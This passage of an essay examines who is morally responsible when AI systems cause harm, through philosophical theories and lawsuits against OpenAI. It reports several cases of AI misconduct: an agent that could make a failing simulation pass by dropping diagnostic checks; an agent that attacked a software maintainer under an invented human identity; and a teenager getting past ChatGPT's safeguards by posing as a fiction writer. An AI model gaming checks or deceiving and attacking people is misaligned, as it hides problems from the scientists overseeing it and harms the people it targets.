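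Whether this would be a serious loss is a separate question. Lauwaert and Oimann consider two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's dignity, and argue that both can be achieved in other ways. A programmer can correct a fault even if no one deserves punishment, and a funeral affirms a dead person's worth. This is only partly convincing. Correcting one fault gives a company no reason to look for the next, and a funeral shows that the dead person mattered to the mourners but not whether he mattered to the company whose product killed him.

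Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "responsibility". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes three gaps. In a culpability gap, no human can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to others why a decision was made. In an active responsibility gap, no one is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. If Matthias's argument succeeds, it establishes only a culpability gap, and a company could still close the other two. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places such constructive proposals between the views of fatalists, who think the gap cannot be resolved, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it.

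### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to talk about control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. They are concerned with forward-looking responsibility. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Most machines can't, but a designer can make a machine behave as if it could. A control gap exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. A chatbot that advises thousands of patients about painkillers, but never asks what else they take, probably has a control gap.

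The test is whether the agent exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk, as the drunk driver does and the sober driver doesn't. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human and have no reason to forgive them in a product. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make this point in reply to critics who read them as saying a machine is good enough once it makes fewer mistakes than a person.

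They argue that enablers have a duty of moral control, a duty to make sure there are no such gaps. They describe four ways to fulfil it. The first is to turn the machine into a real moral agent, which nobody currently knows how to do. The second is meaningful human control, which requires operators who understand the system well enough to step in. The clinic could have a pharmacist approve any advice about medicines, provided she has the time and knowledge to disagree with the model. The third is safety engineering. The developer could add a filter that blocks recommendations of painkillers to anyone taking a blood thinner, or an alert that limits the damage when bad advice gets through. The fourth is social control, which changes the conditions in which the system operates. A regulator might allow the chatbot to book appointments but not to discuss drugs.

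A control gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. A developer that releases a medical chatbot without reasonable safeguards has already failed in its duty, even if the first thousand patients are unharmed. People debating responsibility gaps tend to miss this because they start from an accident and work backwards.

The proposal has weaknesses too. Its definition doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, and people disagree about that. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. That doesn't seem to follow, because a model could carry an unacceptable risk that no available test would have revealed. Its makers would then have the same excuse that Matthias gave them. And a duty to prevent harm doesn't determine what anyone owes the patient once she is in hospital.

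### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there isn't too little responsibility for harm done by AI but too much. He means answerability, and he proposes what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is morally answerable for a harm if two clauses are true of her:

- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She had a duty, before it happened, to guard against harm of that type.

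Neither clause requires her to have done anything wrong, so she may have done everything the duty required and still be answerable because the harm happened. The clauses are a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways of becoming answerable.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Williams used the story to describe "agent-regret", the sorrow of someone whose own action led to something terrible. Kiener uses it to argue that the driver owes the family an answer, because he caused the death and, like every driver, had a duty to guard against hitting people. The family can demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. If they already know he wasn't at fault, he may only need to say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control,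 but they are still entitled to hear it from him.

Answering for an accident is different from giving evidence about it. A witness on the pavement could describe the accident as accurately as the driver, but would not have to justify having been there. So a developer can answer for a neural network without explaining every calculation inside it, but has to give its reasons for releasing the model and describe the precautions it took.

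Other philosophers who write about answerability disagree about the driver. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver did not endorse any reason for hitting a child and has no grounds for driving differently in future, so on Shoemaker's view he isn't answerable for the death.

Kiener's argument against this starts from an idea of John Gardner's about reasons. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and don't do it, even with good justification, I still have a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to them another way, or at least apologising. Kiener applies this to duties to guard against harm. The driver took every precaution, but the precautions failed in their purpose, which was to keep people from being hit. Kiener argues that the next best thing is for the driver to answer to the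 family, because dismissing the death as bad luck would injure them further by treating their loss as no concern of his. Kiener admits that the argument is not conclusive, and claims only that strict answerability best explains what the driver ought to do.

One can object to the inference from the beach case to the lorry case, because the parent didn't do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver did everything that anyone could have asked of him. Perhaps the accident gave the driver a new duty to treat a grieving family decently, as Piovarchy's remarks on the case suggest. Kiener thinks the difference between an old duty and a new one does not matter for his purposes, since the driver has to answer for the accident either way. It does not matter for the patient either, because she wants to know whether the developer owes her an explanation, and on both accounts it does.

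Strict answerability, like strict liability, does not depend on intention or negligence. But strict liability is a legal rule about conviction, punishment or compensation, and someone who is strictly liable cannot escape by proving that she took care. Someone who is strictly answerable has to give an answer, but she is cleared of blame if it shows that she took proper care. A developer could therefore accept strict answerability without accepting that it must pay for every accident.

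In the clinic's case, the developer meets both clauses. Its model contributed to the bleeding, and a company that supplies a model for medical use has a duty to guard against dangerous medical advice. The clinic and many of the people who worked on the product also meet both clauses, which is why Kiener describes an abundance of responsibility. How strongly each of them must answer for the harm is part of the wider problem of sharing responsibility.

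Kiener's view does not cover every case, because the duty is to guard against particular types of harm. If a medical chatbot caused a type of harm that nobody associates with such products, it isn't clear that anyone had a duty to guard against it, so the second clause might not be met. We would then have to decide again how broadly to describe the harm. Kiener's view does better in the more common case, where people knew about the type of harm and took every reasonable precaution against it.

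Defenders of the gap can also object that an answer isn't blame, so the culpability gap remains. Kiener replies that there is a gap only where responsibility is needed as well as absent. For example, nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't consider that a gap. Once there is a fair practice of making people answer, he doubts that we would also need blame, unless the answers revealed that someone was at fault. Kiener expects a lot from explanations, as Da Silva's point about redress suggests, although insurance or strict liability could pay a hospital bill without anyone being to blame.

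### Responsibility for what somebody else did

Goetze accepts that often no one is to blame for harm done by an autonomous system, but argues that its makers must still take responsibility. He models this on vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for what another person or thing has done. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they didn't understand what it is to be a parent.

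Goetze explains this with what he calls moral entanglement. Parents shape their children, so it is unclear where the parents' agency ends and the child's begins. The same is true of dog owners and their dogs and, more weakly, of citizens and their states. The closer the connection is to a person's identity, the stronger her reason to take on the duties of someone who was at fault. If the entanglement is strong, that reason can become an obligation.

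Goetze argues that the people who build AI systems are entangled with them in two ways. They choose the training data, decide what the system should be rewarded for and judge when it has learned enough, so their intentions shape its behaviour even when they can't predict it. They also belong to the profession best placed to anticipate and correct its faults. On this view, when a system causes harm, its builders ought to apologise, explain, offer compensation where they can, and change the system or how they build such systems. They can also take some credit when it does good, as a proud owner can when their dog rescues a stranger.

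*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* uses the same comparison for a different purpose. It says that the law can already assign responsibility through long chains of intention, because it does so when a child or a domestic animal causes harm. Goetze would not accept this as an answer to Matthias, because a legal rule about who pays doesn't establish who is morally responsible, or why.

The comparison with parents fits a small team better than a large company. An engineer who tuned one part of the clinic's model may feel terrible about the patient, but she lacks the developer's authority to open the test records or pay the hospital bill. A company probably can't have an identity in Goetze's sense, let alone feel regret, but it can do nearly everything else on his list. If only the engineer apologises, the patient gets sympathy from someone who can do little to help.

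### Taking responsibility by saying so

Companies often announce after an accident that they take responsibility for it. Kiener and David Enoch have both argued that such a declaration can itself make someone responsible, if they are in the right position to make it. Enoch's example is again the lorry driver, who in his view isn't responsible immediately after the accident but can take responsibility for it, and ought to.

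One objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. A baker in another city wouldn't become responsible for the patient's bleeding by announcing that she took responsibility for it, and the patient might find the announcement insulting. Kiener can reply that, under his theory of strict answerability, the developer was already answerable, along with many others, before it said anything. The patient can't question all of them, and picking one would seem arbitrary. By taking responsibility, the developer gives the patient permission to hold it answerable, so singling it out is no longer unfair.

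A company can make this kind of commitment if, as Pettit argues, its authorised spokespersons can bind it with their words. Before any accident happens, it can promise to answer questions, pay for treatment and correct the model. But announcing that it takes responsibility does not make the company blameworthy, because blame requires fault, and does not clear anyone else. An engineer who hid a bad test result is still to blame after the chief executive says that the company takes full responsibility.

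Refusing to make a declaration doesn't free the company from responsibility either. Neither of Kiener's clauses mentions consent, so a developer that disclaims responsibility for medical advice in its terms of service is still just as answerable to the patient, though the disclaimer might affect what she can recover in court.

A company's declaration of responsibility is most useful to an injured person if it says who will answer her questions, which test records she or an inspector may see, and who will pay for her treatment. If the company then does none of this, she can complain that it has broken its word. If the chief executive says only that the company takes full responsibility, the injured person has nothing specific to hold it to.

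## How is responsibility shared among developers, deployers and users?

Hundreds of people may contribute to an AI system before it hurts anyone, and the injured person has to work out which of them to ask. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for its results. People then tend to blame either whoever is in charge or the institution as a whole. Thompson objected to both because neither involves asking what each official did and knew.

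In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s because of faults in its software and design. *No One to Blame* lists three other barriers to accountability from her work. Companies blame harm on bugs, people shift responsibility to a convenient target, and owners profit from a system while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

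Lawsuits over a killing in Connecticut show how many parties can be blamed for one harm. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Fortune (2025) reports that they sued both OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. A related federal suit names OpenAI, Sam Altman, certain employees and investors. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026), a judge allowed that suit to continue in April 2026. He decided only that the state case did not displace the federal one, not whether any defendant was responsible.

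### Sharing blame without dividing it

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that someone can be fully responsible for a wrong without being the only person responsible. In a passage that Kiener quotes, he says that responsibility is not like a pie, and that when more people join in a wrong it "may be multiplied". His reason is that the presence of another wrongdoer doesn't excuse anyone. On this view, a developer can't reduce its own responsibility just by taking on more partners.

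Compensation differs from blame because there is a fixed sum to divide. If the clinic pays the whole hospital bill for the patient on warfarin, the developer has nothing left to pay. A court might assign 70 per cent of the bill to the clinic and 30 per cent to the developer, but it would not follow that the developer deserves only 30 per cent of the blame it would have deserved if it alone had been at fault.

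How each party contributed might still affect how much blame it deserves. Kiener imagines two crashes involving Carol, the lead engineer of a self-driving car, and Dan, who uses it. Neither has been careless. In one crash, an anomaly in Carol's software and the settings Dan has chosen both make the car accelerate, and either alone would have caused the crash. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their usual example is two assassins whose bullets hit the victim at the same moment, each enough to kill.

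The other crash is a case of joint causation. Carol's software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up, and Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car skids. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the skid.

Carol could offer an excuse for either crash. For the one with two sufficient causes, she could say that it would have happened without her. That excuse fails, as it did for the members of a unanimous committee, because Dan and both assassins could use it too. For the crash in the fog, she could say that her software did no harm until Dan changed the tyres. But Dan could also say that his tyres would have done no harm without her software.

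The philosopher Sara Bernstein proposes that people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to their causal contribution. Kiener accepts the principle but rejects her argument for it, which he thinks confuses partly causing an outcome with causing part of it. If two assassins shoot a victim and it takes both bullets to kill, neither assassin has caused half a death, and each is responsible for the whole death.

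The principle also doesn't settle whether Carol is more responsible when her fault was sufficient for the crash or when it was only necessary. On theories that treat causation as a transfer of energy, she contributes more when her fault was sufficient. On David Lewis's theory, a cause must make a difference to what happens, so she contributes more in the fog, where the car would not have crashed without her software. Bernstein concludes that the comparison depends on which theory of causation is right.

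That is a good reason not to measure blame by causal contribution alone. What each person knew and could reasonably have done matters more. Suppose Carol had seen the problem with fog in her tests and released the software anyway, while Dan bought his tyres on a garage's advice. The causes of the crash are the same as before, but now Carol deserves a good deal of blame and Dan none. Kiener thinks that answerability, unlike blame, doesn't come in degrees, so Dan still owes an injured passenger an explanation. But a person who is more responsible has a stronger obligation to explain, and it may be right to ask that person first.

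Suppose Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have done so if the settings had not. Kiener says only Dan has to answer for the crash, because Carol's fault never took effect. Carol was lucky, but her backup system still needs repair to prevent another crash.

Kiener thinks joint causation is the most common pattern in harm from AI. Layered safeguards are one reason to agree. If the developer's filter and the clinic's pharmacist both check the chatbot's advice, a dangerous answer reaches a patient only when both miss it. The filter's failure is a poor excuse for the pharmacist, because the clinic employs her knowing that filters sometimes fail. The developer can't excuse that failure either by saying that it expected someone else to check.

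A deployer's responsibility also grows with the power it gives a system. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to grant it and what evidence to keep. In his example, a laboratory asks an AI agent to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which might hide the problem the scientists needed to know about. The developer is responsible for training a model that takes such shortcuts. But the laboratory chose to let the agent change the settings without review, when it could have restricted the agent to reading the logs.

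### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's accident can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little power to prevent it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

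The 2018 Uber case, in which only the safety driver faced criminal charges, fits much of this description. She was looking at her phone shortly before the car hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and the US National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause. But the board also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

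The driver could have braked if she had been watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always works, which people do badly, and it should have planned for a lapse like hers. If responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them, neither is excused by the other's failures.

There is some evidence that people judge such cases in the machine's favour. Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in 2020 in which participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine were driving together. If only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. The cases were invented, and a real jury hears far more evidence. But if jurors reason the same way, a company could escape some of the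 blame by keeping a person at the wheel. The clinic could do something similar by having its pharmacist approve hundreds of answers an hour.

Employees of AI companies may be easy to blame too, because some of them don't know what standards they should meet. *No One to Blame* analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 with technical backgrounds, seven with legal ones and seven who worked on the social side of the technology. Two themes came up in the interviews but not in the academic papers reviewed for the study. One was the flat assertion that certain actors cannot face sanctions, and the other was a lack of awareness of accountability standards, or of any contact with them. The researchers found their interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so the study can't establish how common such views are. An employer that never taught an engineer the relevant standard would share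 the blame if she failed to meet it.

### The misuse defence

Developers can also blame the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Altman. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* calls this the first known wrongful death suit against an AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, including the one he used. They say it drew him further into despair when a trusted person might have encouraged him to get professional help.

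The complaint describes Adam's death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The family alleges that one of OpenAI's choices was to use request-blocking technology to protect copyrighted material but not for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The family also says that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. These figures come from Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter that openly takes the family's side.

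OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes its claim that the harm resulted, at least in part, from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company pointed out that its terms of service forbid asking for advice about suicide. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a medicine he was taking had worsened his depression. According to Orlins, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services more than 100 times, and that he got past its safeguards by saying he was building a character for a story. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

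The courts have not settled the dispute. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court order on coordinating the suits against OpenAI, lists Raine among them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits, though the Focal is a small local site. Eight US states filed their own suits in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

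Some earlier cases ended without a verdict. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, was sued over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become obsessed with one of them. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several others. A settlement can compensate a family and spare them a trial, but it doesn't decide who was at fault, and the public may never see the evidence.

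OpenAI makes two arguments in its reply in the Raine case. The first is that Adam's illness and circumstances led to his death. Even if OpenAI's account of his history is true, ChatGPT could also have contributed, just as Dan's tyres and Carol's software both contributed to the crash. The second argument is that Adam misused the product. But OpenAI's terms of service forbade this use, so it is hard to see how it could have been unforeseeable. The terms are also a weak basis for blaming Adam, because a frightened 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about suicide is not much like a customer who ignores the instructions for a power drill, and he is one of the people the safeguards are supposed to protect.

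OpenAI's claims about referrals and the invented character are more relevant, because they concern the care it took. Novelists have good reasons to write about suicide, and a chatbot that refused to discuss it in any story would fail them. But a teenager could easily pretend to be writing a story, so OpenAI should have tested for that. If its monitoring had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, it also had grounds to doubt that he was only writing fiction. His chat logs were under seal when OpenAI replied, so outsiders could not check either side's excerpts against them.

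Misuse is a developer's concern when the developer can describe it well enough to guard against it without restricting other users too much. This is true even when the user is guilty. Someone who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners is fully to blame for the fraud, but the developer may also be to blame if it ignored an obvious way to prevent it.

OpenAI makes a better argument in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports its position that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A librarian who helps a stranger find a book about rifles is not usually to blame for what he does with it, and refusing everyone who asked would be unfair to hunters and historians. But this defence would not cover her if he had told her whom he wanted to shoot.

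### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account months earlier.

OpenAI has confirmed part of the story. CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company banned Van Rootselaar's account in 2025 after flagging it for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account.

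The plaintiffs say that OpenAI knew more than this suggests. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports their claim that two employees who reviewed the account in June 2025 saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia, which sued in September 2026, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. This allegation matters most for Altman's personal blame, but for now it rests on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting.

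Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police is a legal question as well as a moral one. In California, the best-known duty of this kind comes from Tarasoff (1976), in which a student told a therapist at his university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. One of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, a victim's husband, has invoked this duty against OpenAI.

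In November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 suits. It argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so the duty doesn't apply, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Infobae reports that OpenAI also said use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

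Those claims are a good defense against the charge that OpenAI should have predicted an attack on that school, but a weaker one against the charge that it should have reported a dangerous person. The police can speak to someone without knowing the target, and they can look for things that a chat log doesn't contain, such as whether she has a gun. Requiring the risk to be imminent also seems too strict, because someone planning an attack months ahead might not meet that test while there is still plenty of time to stop her.

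Companies also have reason to be cautious about reporting users. People write violent stories, vent their anger and say things they don't mean, and reporting all of them would send armed officers to the homes of harmless people. The warning signs may also look clearer now, after the shooting, than they did in June 2025. It would help to know how many similar accounts OpenAI's reviewers saw around that time, and how many of those users hurt anyone.

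The moral case for a duty to report the threat rests on what the company knew, how easy it would have been to call the police, and the likelihood that nobody else had read the messages. It applies even if a chatbot isn't a therapist. If trained reviewers judged the threat credible and said so, OpenAI ought to have called the police. If they were unsure, the decision not to call is easier to defend. The ban doesn't settle whether OpenAI did enough, since it protected the company's service from her but didn't protect anybody in the town. As with safety tests, a company shouldn't be able to escape the duty by not looking, so a developer that runs a chatbot for millions of people should also have a duty to look for serious threats.

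Altman has apologised for not alerting the authorities, and OpenAI has promised to report credible threats in future. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). An explanation of the failure would have required evidence, but the province's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

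The public may now see much of it. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The public can learn from the logs what Van Rootselaar wrote and how ChatGPT responded, but not what the reviewers told their managers. The judge has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, and she was due on 17 December to hear its request to move the cases to British Columbia.

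A similar question arises when users are a danger to themselves. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, 23 days after he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. His parents allege that it knew his age and never alerted them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes his mother as saying, "I was asleep in the same house." Telling a parent is a smaller step than calling the police, but it could endanger a child whose parents are violent. A developer would need someone to call in those cases too.

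### When a model's weights are public

OpenAI could flag and ban Van Rootselaar's account because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. These developers can't ban a user or withdraw a faulty copy. They also can't see conversations on other people's machines, so they can hardly have a duty to warn the police about a user's messages.

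The responsibility of a developer that publishes its model depends mostly on the decision to publish, which it can't reverse. Because users can alter the model and remove its safeguards, the developer should test how dangerous the model is without them before releasing it. A person who removes the safeguards and passes the model on takes over much of the developer's role, including the duty to consider who might get hurt. A business that runs the model for customers can keep logs and close accounts, so it is in much the same position as OpenAI was in June 2025.

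Sometimes nobody can identify the person in control of an AI agent. *No One to Blame* discusses an incident involving OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. One of these agents attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its proposed change to his project's code. The agent used an invented human identity, and the researchers could not identify its operator. Somebody had set it up and could have switched it off, but the maintainer could not know whom to ask.

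## Do competition and weak regulation excuse a company?

A developer can admit that it took a risk with other people's safety and still deny that it deserves blame. It can say that it followed the rules governments set, that a rival would have built the same model with fewer precautions, that it would have lost too much by slowing down alone, or that all of society is responsible for safety. Executives often combine these arguments, but they depend on different facts.

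### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman defended the pursuit of profit in a 1970 article for the New York Times Magazine. Executives work for a company's owners, who usually want to make as much money as possible. Friedman argued that an executive who spends the owners' money on a social goal is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax, which is a job for elected governments. One of his examples was a company that cuts pollution by more than the law requires or its own interests justify. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't pay for safety tests that the law doesn't require and that don't benefit the company.

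But Friedman also said that executives must respect society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". If ethical custom forbids endangering strangers for money, then Friedman's rule forbids it too. He also accepted that owners can set up a company for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their investors accepted a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' financial interests.

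The argument that weak regulation excuses a company works best when lawmakers have already considered the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they can keep up. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If no law covers what a new model can do, that is usually because legislators haven't considered it yet, so a company can't treat the lack of a law as permission.

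Lobbying weakens the argument further. Friedman left the limits on business to the state because the state answers to voters, so a company that helps to set those limits can't call them somebody else's decision. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government, and the governor vetoed the bill. A company may oppose a bill it thinks is bad, and legislators need to hear from people who know the technology. But a company that has argued against a precaution has to defend leaving it out, and can't just point out that the law doesn't require it.

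Supporting a law doesn't settle whether a company is excused, either. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a later California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher reports that Anthropic then wrote a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law, and kept its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies). Anyone using Friedman's defence for Anthropic would have to explain why the company's legal duties should be so much weaker than what it says safety requires.

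### "Someone less careful will build it"

In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who can't find work. A laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. AI companies give similar reasons for existing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

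People also make a weaker claim, that their own contribution is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover answered it in 1975 with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village. A hundred villagers are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. At first, each bandit steals one bowl. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the whole village still goes hungry.

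In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody noticeably by itself. A developer whose model adds only slightly to the danger from a dozen similar models is in much the same position as one of the torturers.

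George has a better argument than the bandits, because he thinks refusing would make things worse. Whether he is right depends on whether refusing would add more risk than it removes. Suppose a careful AI company adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in the next ten years, and two rivals add 5 points each, for a total of about 12. If the careful company closes, its 2 points disappear, but the rivals may hire its engineers, take its customers and grow more reckless. They might also slow down, because they have one less competitor. Closing makes the world more dangerous only if the rivals' combined risk rises by more than 2 points, a fifth of its current 10. If each rival's risk rises to 5.5 points, the total falls to 11 and the company should have closed. If each rises to 6.5, the total rises to 13 and it should have stayed open.

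If a disaster would kill a million people, changing its probability by one percentage point changes the expected deaths by 10,000, and even a thousandth of a point changes them by ten. But nobody can estimate such risks to within a whole point, so nobody knows which side of the break-even line a real company falls on. The people who make the estimate also stand to earn a great deal if it favors the company.

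Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can make its rivals safer. When new recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. The argument therefore gives Anthropic a stronger reason to stay in business than to be first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into the race to build AI faster as well as the race to the top, and that its own safety standards are still woefully inadequate.

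The argument also depends on the company staying more careful than whoever would replace it. Every precaution it drops to keep up makes it more like the rival it warned about. A good reason for entering the industry doesn't excuse carelessness afterwards. If George takes the job and lets a pathogen escape because he didn't check a seal, he is still to blame for the illnesses that follow, even if the other chemist would have been worse.

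### Two kinds of race

Companies often say they would like to be more careful but can't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer slowing down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits two different games. In the tables below, companies A and B each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, counting profit and anything else their leaders care about.

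**Prisoner's dilemma: rushing always pays**

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Assurance game: care pays if the rival is careful too**

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if company B is careful, company A gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. So A rushes whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. An inspector who proved to A that B was being careful would not change A's choice, because A would still get more by rushing. Inspection would need to be combined with a penalty. A fine of 2 points for rushing would make being careful the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

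In the assurance game, A wants to be careful as long as B is, perhaps because its leaders fear an accident more than they value extra customers. If A puts the probability that B will be careful at p, care is worth 4p to A on average, and rushing is worth 3p + (1 − p). Care is worth more when p is above one half, so A will be careful if it thinks B probably will be. An inspector whom both companies trust could convince each that the other is being careful, and then neither would need the threat of a fine. Verification alone would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

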